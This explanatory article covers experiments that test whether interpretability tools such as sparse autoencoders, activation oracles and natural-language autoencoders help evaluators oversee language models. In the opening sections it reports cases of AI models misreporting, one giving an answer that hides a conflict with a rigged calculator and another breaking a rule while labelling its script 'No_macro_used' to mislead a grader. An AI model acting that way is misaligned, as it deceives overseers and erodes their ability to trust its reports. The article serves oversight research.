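# Experimental Designs for Measuring Whether Interpretability Tools Improve Oversight

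## What oversight uplift is and what an experiment must isolate

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it produces tools, which are programs that turn a language model's internal numbers into something a person can read, or that change those numbers and show the effect on the model's replies. People often build these tools to improve oversight, the job of deciding whether a model's answers and conduct deserve trust. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the step from mechanistic understanding to safer systems largely untested. The direct test of whether a tool improves oversight is an experiment in which some evaluators get the tool, comparable evaluators go without it, and both groups judge the same model on the same task. The difference between the two groups'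 scores is the oversight uplift.

Anthropic faced a typical oversight question when it audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a transcript in which a user asks the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer is 491, but the test's calculator is rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reports 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions tell it to report results accurately. Someone who has only the transcript can see the mismatch but not the reason for it. The model may have hidden the result on purpose, or it may have ignored the calculator and relied on its own arithmetic.

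The auditors then used a system that describes in words the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later went back to that stored answer. References to deception appeared only where the model wrote the misreported number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A second method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also pointed to a precomputed answer.

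The explanation may well be right, but it is less clear whether the auditors needed the tool to reach it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour that left out the cause, and asked for their five best guesses without showing them any activations. Each model ranked the right cause first in all ten of its attempts. The tool could still have helped an auditor choose among several plausible guesses, but the case study cannot show whether it did, because it has no group of auditors working without the tool.

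### Evaluators, targets and tools

The evaluator is the person or AI agent who must judge, predict or investigate a model, called the target model. Black-box tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. One example is prefilling, where the evaluator writes the first words of the target's reply and lets the target continue. White-box tools use the target's weights or activations.

The case for white-box tools is that a model's outputs can fail to show how it produced them. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may run very different computations, one of them a brittle shortcut, and that a model able to recognise a test may behave well only during tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Instructed not to use macros in a script, the model used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used"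 with the value "True". Descriptions of its activations contained reasoning about misleading a grader, none of which appeared in its visible text.

Five white-box tools recur in the experiments, and they give the evaluator quite different things to work with.

The logit lens is the simplest. A language model's last step converts its final activation into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an activation from an earlier layer, so the evaluator sees which tokens score highest at that point.

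A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that splits an activation into a few active features, each of which can be given a short label. A person, or more often another language model, writes the label after looking at texts that activate the feature. In the experiments of Karvonen and colleagues, the evaluator chose up to 32 token positions per request and received the 15 strongest features at each, with their labels. Some concepts may have no feature.

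An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presented these oracles as a general-purpose method, and developers usually build one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. The evaluator chooses the question. For example, in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers asked the oracle whether the target believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They asked with the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

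A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, does not need to be asked a question. It consists of two language models: one writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The auditors used an NLA on the arithmetic transcript. Its descriptions are easy to read but often include false details, such as a quotation that is not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes that recur across tokens.

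Steering changes the target's activations instead of reading them. Researchers take the difference between activations on contrasting examples, such as honest and untruthful versions of a statement, and add it to the target's activations while the target writes. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave their AI auditor both the steered reply and the ordinary one to compare.

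### The quantity to estimate

Let $S$ be the evaluator's score on a case. The uplift is

$$U = \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{with tool}] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{without tool}],$$

where the average runs over cases, evaluators and any randomness in the evaluators' behaviour. Barez and colleagues propose two measures of this form for human evaluators. One subtracts the probability of correctly predicting the model's behaviour without an explanation from the probability with one. The other does the same for the probability of fixing an error.

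Suppose evaluators judge whether the model concealed something in each of 200 transcripts. With the transcript alone, they get 136 right, or 68%. With the transcript and an SAE, they get 148 right, or 74%, so the uplift $U$ is 6 percentage points. The 74% alone would not show whether the SAE helped.

The 6 points are a net figure. The tool might have corrected 24 wrong verdicts and made 12 right ones wrong. If it had made 24 right ones wrong, the uplift would be zero even though the tool had changed 48 verdicts. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar. Their tools' outputs sometimes improved an AI evaluator's predictions, but misleading or unhelpful outputs cancelled the gains.

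The figure also depends on what the no-tool evaluators may do. If they could ask the target follow-up questions, they might get 150 right, and the SAE would then be a point worse than conversation. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder. When ordinary prompting can already bring out the behaviour, an apparent gain from a white-box tool may only reflect better questioning. Wang and colleagues test white-box tools as an addition to black-box access, because an auditor with access to activations could almost certainly also prompt the model.

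### Accuracy, information and uplift

Oversight uplift means that an evaluator judges better because of a tool's output. People often confuse this with the claims that the output is accurate or that it contains information the evaluator lacked. Each of the three claims needs its own evidence.

Accuracy is the easiest to check, since researchers can pick cases in which they know what the activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five such tests and found that NLA descriptions became more informative over training, though on one classification test Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. They also note that a language model with the full input text would probably score well on all five. The tests are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but they cannot show that an evaluator who has the transcript would learn anything from the descriptions. For activation oracles, even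 accuracy is doubtful, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) repeats a warning from one oracle's developers that it often answers when its confidence is low.

An accurate answer may also be redundant. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. The evaluator could have found the same answer by reading the transcript.

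Zhong and colleagues state the link between information and uplift as a theorem. An evaluator has a record $D$ of the model's past answers and the model's own explanation $V$, and must predict its yes-or-no output $Y$ on a new input $X$. The tool adds an output $W$. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that lacks $W$, and $A_1$ the accuracy of the best one that has it. The theorem puts limits on the gain:

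$$0 \le A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(W;Y \mid X,D,V)}{2}}.$$

The quantity $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$. If $I$ is zero, the best predictor gains nothing from the tool, however accurate the tool is. The bound is loose when $I$ is above zero, since it allows a gain of 5 percentage points from only 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a fair yes-or-no answer. The theorem is therefore more useful for ruling out gains than for forecasting their size.

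A real evaluator's uplift $U$ can be lower or higher than the theorem implies for the best possible predictor. An ideal predictor ignores a useless readout, so $A_1 - A_0$ is never negative, but such a readout can mislead a real evaluator and make $U$ negative. A real evaluator can also gain from a tool that adds no information in the formal sense. For example, an SAE that points to the one relevant page of a hundred-page transcript will help the evaluator, though a text search might have done the same. The uplift for that evaluator is real, but it isn't evidence that the model's internals supplied anything new.

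An evaluator can also fail to use the useful information a tool provides. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, call this the tool-to-agent gap, and trace it to AI investigators that under-used a tool, could not separate signal from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. An experiment can detect this failure by measuring the tool and the evaluator separately. Wang and colleagues did so with models they had trained to show a demographic bias on medical questions. They measured the share of tokens from a method related to the logit lens that were relevant to the bias, and separately graded the auditor's final description of the bias from 1 to 5. A high share with a low grade would indicate that the problem was in how the auditor used the readout.

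### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the standard classification of interpretability tests, which distinguishes three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts, such as doctors making diagnoses, do the real task or a shortened version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the tool with explanations written by people, which is a demanding baseline. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants might predict a model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what change to the input would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). Functionally-grounded evaluation scores a formal property, such as how sparse a model is, without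 involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model. As a general rule, they say the claim should match the type of evaluation.

The boundaries between these levels are unclear in practice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) counts a task as application-grounded when the intended users perform it, expert or not, and places prediction of an AI's decision closer to the human-grounded level. AI evaluators make the boundaries even less clear, because the 2017 scheme assumes that an experiment without people also lacks a realistic task. But an AI agent that routinely audits models is the tool's intended user. For oversight, it makes sense to consider the evaluator and the task separately, as in the following placement of the main designs.

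| Design | Evaluator | Task | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a model before release | Professional auditors or their AI agents | The real decision | Application-grounded |
| Sandwiching | People too weak for the task, scored against experts | A hard task that experts can do | Between application- and human-grounded |
| Investigation of a planted behaviour | People or AI agents | Find a behaviour that researchers trained in | Simplified application-grounded |
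| Prediction of outputs | Lay people or AI agents | Forward or counterfactual simulation | Human-grounded, or its AI equivalent |
| Reconstruction or sparsity score | None | None | Functionally-grounded |

The last row cannot yield an estimate of $U$ because nobody makes a judgement. In the first row an evaluator does make one, but Karvonen and colleagues observe that interpretability tools matter most where no other method can check the answer, such as when a model internally represents a prompt as a likely test without saying so. Researchers cannot score the evaluator's judgement in those cases.

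### The parts of a design

An uplift experiment therefore has to fix five things, and the arithmetic transcript shows what each involves.

1. The task should resemble the judgement at stake. Evaluators might read transcripts in which a model departs from a calculator's result and decide whether it concealed the result deliberately.
2. The ground truth has to come from somewhere other than the tool. Nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 intended, so researchers either train a model to have a known hidden behaviour or ask a question that they can settle by running the model, such as whether it would still override the calculator on a problem too hard to solve unaided.
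3. The comparison arm should differ from the tool arm only in the tool. Its evaluators need the same transcripts, the same time and the same freedom to question the target.
4. The choice of evaluator limits what the experiment can find. One who can already guess the cause from the transcript leaves the tool little room to help, while a weak one may gain from almost any hint.
5. The measure determines what counts as judging better. Plain accuracy treats a false accusation and a missed deception as equal errors, which an overseer may not, and a single score cannot reveal whether evaluators followed the tool when it was wrong, which calls for a separate measure of reliance.

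## Asking evaluators to predict what the model will do

Ground truth is often the hardest thing to obtain in an oversight experiment, but prediction tasks provide it with little effort. Evaluators predict what the target model will output, then researchers run the model and count how often the predictions were right. Nobody has to know why the model behaved as it did. A model is simulatable to the extent that evaluators can predict its outputs, and a tool passes the test if they predict more accurately with it than without it.

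Most of the tools in these experiments are explanations that evaluators read. Many of these are black-box tools, because the target model itself generates them. The protocol works just as well for a white-box tool, as long as the evaluator can read its output.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the evaluator sees an input and predicts the target model's output on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version also gave the evaluator an explanation of that output, which can make the task trivial. LIME, for example, approximates a model near one input with a weighted sum of features, and its explanation includes a predicted probability that nearly reveals the model's answer. Researchers call this problem answer leakage. It also affects explanations in words, which can state the conclusion. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed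 a score that corrects for it.

Counterfactual simulation avoids most of the leakage, because the explanation is about one input and the prediction is about another. Where Doshi-Velez and Kim had left the edit to the participants, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, supplied it themselves and asked for the new output, which is easier to do at scale. Later studies mostly follow this two-phase version:

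1. The researchers give the target an input, such as a patient's profile, and record its answer ("heart disease") and its explanation ("mainly because of age").
2. They edit the profile, perhaps making the patient twenty years younger, and run the target again. They keep this second answer hidden from the evaluator.
3. The evaluator sees the original profile, the target's answer and the edited profile, and predicts the hidden answer.
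4. The evaluator then gets the explanation as well and predicts again.
5. The researchers score both predictions against the hidden answer and subtract the first score from the second.

The simulatability gain is the average difference over many edits, which is the uplift $U$ with predictive accuracy as the score. The evaluator has the target's original answer in both phases, so the gain measures what the explanation adds beyond that answer.

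### Hase and Bansal's controls

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses. The methods explained small neural networks, some trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and others to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Their forward test kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. Participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then restudied the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. An explanation could therefore help only by teaching something general about the model. In the counterfactual test, participants also made predictions both before and after seeing explanations.

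Hase and Bansal also used controls to prevent misleadingly high scores. A person who ignores the model and answers the question correctly will predict an accurate model quite well, so the study included equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong. Hase and Bansal also chose the edits so that the model kept its original prediction half the time. They required an answer on every input, because otherwise a method could look good by explaining a few cases precisely and leaving users to skip the rest.

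Few methods helped. Only two of twenty comparisons passed the 5% significance threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, and a method that shows the user a similar known example raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, each with a 95% interval of about 9 points either way. Participants rated a composite of several methods highly, though it had no clear effect on their accuracy. In general, their ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly, so asking people whether an explanation is helpful is a poor substitute for testing them.

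Some of the improvement in the before-and-after comparison could come from practice, because participants saw every test item twice and, in the forward test, also studied the examples twice. A second group that went through both rounds without explanations would measure the effect of practice. An AI evaluator that starts each round with no memory of the last would not have this problem.

### Precision and generality

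*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write freely. In one example, GPT-4 answered yes to the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?", explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about how the model answers related questions.

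To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions. Let $C^*$ be the set of those questions to which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ the answer a reader infers for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the answer the target actually gives. Simulation precision is the share of matches:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')].$$

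Simulation generality measures how varied those questions are. It is one minus their average pairwise similarity $\alpha$, for which word overlap is one option:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x',x'' \in C^*}[\alpha(x',x'')].$$

Suppose the language models write ten questions about pork in Casablanca. A reader can infer GPT-4's answers to six of them from the explanation, and GPT-4 gives the inferred answer to five of those six. Precision is 5/6, or 83%. If the six questions have an average similarity of 0.3, generality is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. Across the explanations in the study, precision and generality were essentially uncorrelated.

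Annotators disagreed about which new questions they could answer from a model's explanation. One explanation compared average lifespans to justify the answer that a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought they could infer the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought they could not, because the explanation gave no lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore asked annotators to judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, logically implied an answer to the new question. Annotators could fill gaps with common knowledge. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores, while "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks. Under this rule, a model that wrongly treats pigs as non-omnivores loses precision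 even if it follows its own explanation perfectly. Agreement between annotators was still only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and GPT-3.5's had a precision of about 77%. To check the measure, the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. An explanation's precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found it.

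The study had no arm without explanations, so none of these figures measures uplift. An evaluator who just repeats the target's original answer will be right 80% of the time if the target gives that same answer to 80% of the related questions. Precision also leaves out the questions that an explanation does not settle, about 41% of those the language models wrote for this task. Precision is best read as a measure of how often an explanation misleads someone who believes it.

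### Which explanations help

Later studies restored the no-explanation arm. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used it to compare a model's own explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. They found these parts by altering the input and observing how the output changed, then described them using a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The targets were three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a target's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another about the same passage, for 1,204 such pairs of questions.

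| Explanation given to the evaluator | Gain in exact matches, in percentage points (range over three targets) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the target wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word, quoted | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification the target wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attributed text, reworded fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
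| Most influential word, quoted | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Much of the seemingly large improvement may come from leaving the passage out of the evaluator's prompt, which contained only the two questions and the target's answer. An explanation that quoted or summarised the passage therefore gave the evaluator text it needed to answer the second question. Even a randomly chosen sentence produced a gain of 4.5 points for one target, Llama-3-8B, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence. So the attribution method selected better sentences than chance, but an evaluator with the whole passage might not have needed either sentence.

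Hong and Roth also gave the evaluator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict what a different model, the target, would do. The evaluator's predictions improved by 79% to 98% as much as they did with the target's own reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the passage and the question, which any competent reader could have supplied, and only a small part came from information specific to the target.

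### Do models know something special about themselves?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for self-explanations. The researchers tested 18 target models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The targets predicted, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would leave, and in one dataset they chose whom a car should hit. The researchers paired real records that differed in at most two features rather than inventing edits, which avoids medically impossible patients. Five language models served as evaluators, and four of them were also targets.

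Explanations from every target helped. Average accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Because an evaluator who starts high has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also report a normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 9.6 out of a possible 27.5 points, or about 35%. Across the 18 targets, this normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

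They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The target's own explanation did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, calls genuine introspection unlikely. The substitution experiment favours some self-knowledge, since another model's explanation of the same answer should otherwise work equally well. But the substitute explanations still delivered 88% to 95% of the gain. The remaining 5% to 12% matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on a model's account of itself, because an outside model could provide the rest.

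The normalised gain also varied by dataset. It was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from one Gemma model made predictions markedly worse. For between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the target model, all five evaluators predicted incorrectly. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some evaluators might have been wrong without them too.

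### People and AI evaluators on the same edits

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the two-phase protocol with 28 people and with AI evaluators. They compared follow-up questions that language models wrote freely with questions produced by controlled edits based on how people use language. The edits swapped a quantifier ("Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?"), added background facts, or reversed something the question took for granted.

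With explanations from GPT-4, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Participants' written reasons help explain why confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy. People did well when an explanation contained a rule they could apply to the new question. But one participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

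The AI evaluators seemed to gain far more, about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. Much of that gain comes from the scoring. People had to guess every time, whereas the AI evaluators could decline to answer, which counted as an error. In one condition, the share of questions GPT-4.1 answered rose from 39% to 66%, and its overall accuracy rose from 33% to 56%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was almost unchanged, at 84% before and 85% after. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, the overall gain would have been about 10 points instead of 23. The explanations made the evaluator more willing to answer, which has some value, but the human and AI figures are not comparable. Hase and Bansal's design avoided this problem by forcing evaluators to answer.

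### What else moves the score

The same explanations can look useful or useless depending on how the inputs are edited. Very small edits often leave the target's answer unchanged, so there is little to explain. Large edits test the target's world knowledge more than whether its answers follow from its stated reasons. As Mayne and colleagues raised the limit on differing features between paired records from one to five, the normalised gain fell steadily. Language models that write edits from an explanation also tend to produce questions that the explanation addresses, but an overseer may not face such questions.

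The base rate matters because an evaluator can easily predict that the target will repeat its original answer every time. If the target keeps its answer on a share $s$ of the edits, this strategy scores $s$. In Hong and Roth's data, the answer changed on 35% of the questions with added background and 53% of those with a reversed assumption, so the strategy would score 65% and 47%. People's accuracy before they saw any explanation was also higher with added background (76%) than with a reversed assumption (36%). A gain averaged over both kinds of edit depends heavily on the proportion of each.

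Evaluators can also predict changes that don't happen. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, one evaluator, Qwen3-32B, wrongly predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the target's answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20%. Simply telling the evaluator that the target usually keeps its answer might have produced some of that improvement. A comparison arm with that one sentence would be easy to run.

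Prediction scores also have a ceiling, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues calculated that when Qwen3-32B was the target, someone who always knew its most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Stronger evaluators usually gain less. In the same study, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an evaluator from 65% to 77%, and that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash from 79% to 84%. Gemini also gained less as a share of the possible improvement, about 23% compared with 34% for Qwen. The choice of evaluator can also change which tool seems worthwhile. Replacing GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 cut the gain from quoting Llama-3-8B's most influential sentence from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from Llama's written reasoning was still 17.9.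 On naturally occurring behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues found that models' ordinary self-explanations did not help evaluators, and that training models to explain themselves helped weak evaluators and hurt strong ones. A developer planning to use a strong model as the overseer should therefore test the tool on an evaluator of similar strength.

### From prediction to judgement

A positive gain in a well-controlled experiment shows that the evaluator has a better idea of what the target will do. This helps an overseer, who may need to know how the target will behave in untested cases. But the score does not depend on whether the behaviour is acceptable. Hong and Roth told participants to predict the robot's answer even when they thought it was wrong, and Hase and Bansal balanced their data so that knowing the right answer would not help. These are good controls for a prediction task, and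 they deliberately exclude the evaluator's own judgement of right and wrong from the measurement.

In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. An evaluator who predicted the swerve would score a point but would still have to decide whether the model was biased and whether its stated principle was dishonest. Two evaluators could predict the model equally well and disagree on both questions. Buçinca and colleagues found that results on prediction tasks did not carry over to the actual decisions people made with an AI's help, so researchers studying oversight also have to ask evaluators for their verdicts.

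## Testing activation-reading tools on naturally occurring behaviour

Most prediction experiments described so far used patient records, quiz questions or short passages, and most of the explanations came from the target model itself. An auditor usually starts from a strange reply in an ordinary conversation and wants to know what in the prompt caused it. In August 2026 Karvonen and colleagues built a prediction task around that situation to test three activation-reading tools: an activation oracle, an NLA and an SAE. Evaluators with a tool did no better than those with only the transcript.

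### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

The test cases come from a pipeline named CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in which AI models do nearly all the work.

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About nine in ten of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The rest involve system prompts or tool use.
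2. **Screen.** An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 5. It keeps behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of responses. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for every response.
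4. **Verify.** A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Investigations with an average score of at least 8 over five readings go forward.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

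Other edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma made the error 57% of the time when the parameters were named `upper` and `lower`, but only 20% when they were named `range` and `offset`. With a comment explaining what the parameters actually did, the rate was still 73%. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference (93%). Gemma seems to have relied on names that suggest a range rather than on the arithmetic, even though it traced each step correctly.

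The investigator also writes an explanation of the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured rates as ground truth, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A weak investigator may therefore choose uninformative edits, but it cannot produce a wrong label by misunderstanding the behaviour.

### From experiments to labelled claims

Each investigation yields up to two true and two false claims. A claim describes the behaviour, how often it occurs and one edit to the prompt, and asserts that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. Let $r_0$ be the rate before the edit and $r_1$ the rate after it. The label is

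$$\text{true if } |r_1 - r_0| \ge 0.50, \qquad \text{false if } |r_1 - r_0| \le 0.15,$$

and the researchers discard anything in between. Renaming the parameters moved the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. Removing the rest of the script moved it by about 7 points, so a claim about that edit would be false.

The gap between the thresholds allows for sampling noise. With 30 responses in each batch, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. If an edit's true effect is about 30 points, its measured effect could easily fall on either side of a single cut-off.

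The false claims are not easy to spot because each describes an edit that the investigator had thought worth testing. A separate model described each edit without knowing the result, so the wording could not reveal it.

Three filters then removed unsuitable claims. The first dropped vague causes, such as a mix of story elements that makes one character name more likely. The second kept a claim only if the result held when another agent repeated the edit from its description. The third removed edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, the filters and a step that balanced true and false claims cut 4,433 claims to 1,294, of which 682 were true.

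This selection favours causes that someone can state in a sentence, and such causes may also be the easiest to see in a transcript. If so, the filters would leave less for the tools to reveal beyond the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on all 4,433 claims, and the tools still gave no benefit.

### The tool experiment

The evaluator in the main experiment was Claude Opus 4.8. In the no-tool arm, it read the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In each tool arm, it could also make up to five calls to one tool. It chose which part of the transcript each call would examine, with a limit of 32 token positions per call for the NLA and the SAE. All three tools had already helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had planted in models.

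The main score was AUROC, the probability that the evaluator rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the experiment with OpenAI and Google models as evaluators, partly because Claude models had produced the investigations and might have been better at predicting them.

| Evaluator | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
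|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool raised any evaluator's score. The small drops for Opus and GPT-5.5 are best read as no effect, but the NLA and the SAE clearly lowered Gemini's score. All three evaluators had the same claims and tool interface, so that drop must depend partly on how Gemini used the tools' outputs.

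The researchers tried hard to find a setting in which the tools would help, but nothing they tried produced any uplift. They allowed Opus 2, 5 or 10 calls per claim and, for the NLA and SAE, 16, 32 or 64 positions per call. Across these settings, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. They also rewrote the prompts by hand, then had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. For short transcripts, they gave the evaluator the NLA's description of every token at once, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens.

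The result was the same for a smaller target, Qwen3-8B, both with and without reasoning. Visible reasoning raised the transcript-only evaluator's score to 0.87, which might have left the tools little to add. The tools also did not help on the claims where that evaluator was unsure and its score was lower, at 0.78.

### Why the tools did not help

The outputs usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they almost never stated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues took 479 true claims, where a causal link certainly existed, and had a judge model search the NLA descriptions for an explicit statement of that link. It found one for 3 of the claims, or 0.6%. Searching every token in the transcript, rather than only those the evaluator had picked, raised this to 1.2%.

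Weaker clues were common. A judge that did not know the labels found at least one description supporting the proposed link in 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The frequency of these clues alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60. But the evaluator already reached 0.77 on these claims from the transcript, and adding the clue rates to its predictions changed that by only 0.001. The descriptions carried information about the answer, but almost none that a reader of the transcript lacked, which is the redundancy that the theorem of Zhong and colleagues describes.

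The tools did affect the evaluator's answers. With the NLA, the evaluator changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and more than four-fifths of those changes were towards predicting no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Opus may have taken the lack of a stated link as evidence that there was no link.

That inference succeeded in one case from earlier runs and failed in another. In the first, a user asked for a small model to power a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that generate text and those that only encode it, so the evaluator concluded that the edit would have no effect and lowered its probability of an effect from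 0.50 to 0.25. The edit did have no effect.

In the second, Gemma had to write an introduction for a tabloid headline about a television star who gave "the crew more than expected", and it invented a story of secret charity. Replacing "crew" with "fans" removed that story. The description at the word "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show. The evaluator again took this as a sign that the edit would not matter and lowered its probability that the edit would change the behaviour from 0.34 to 0.20, this time wrongly.

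Some NLA descriptions misled the evaluator. In one case, Gemma called a tool for the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the default value of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the evaluator wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, the evaluator had noticed that the name appeared only in that default and had leaned towards the right answer.

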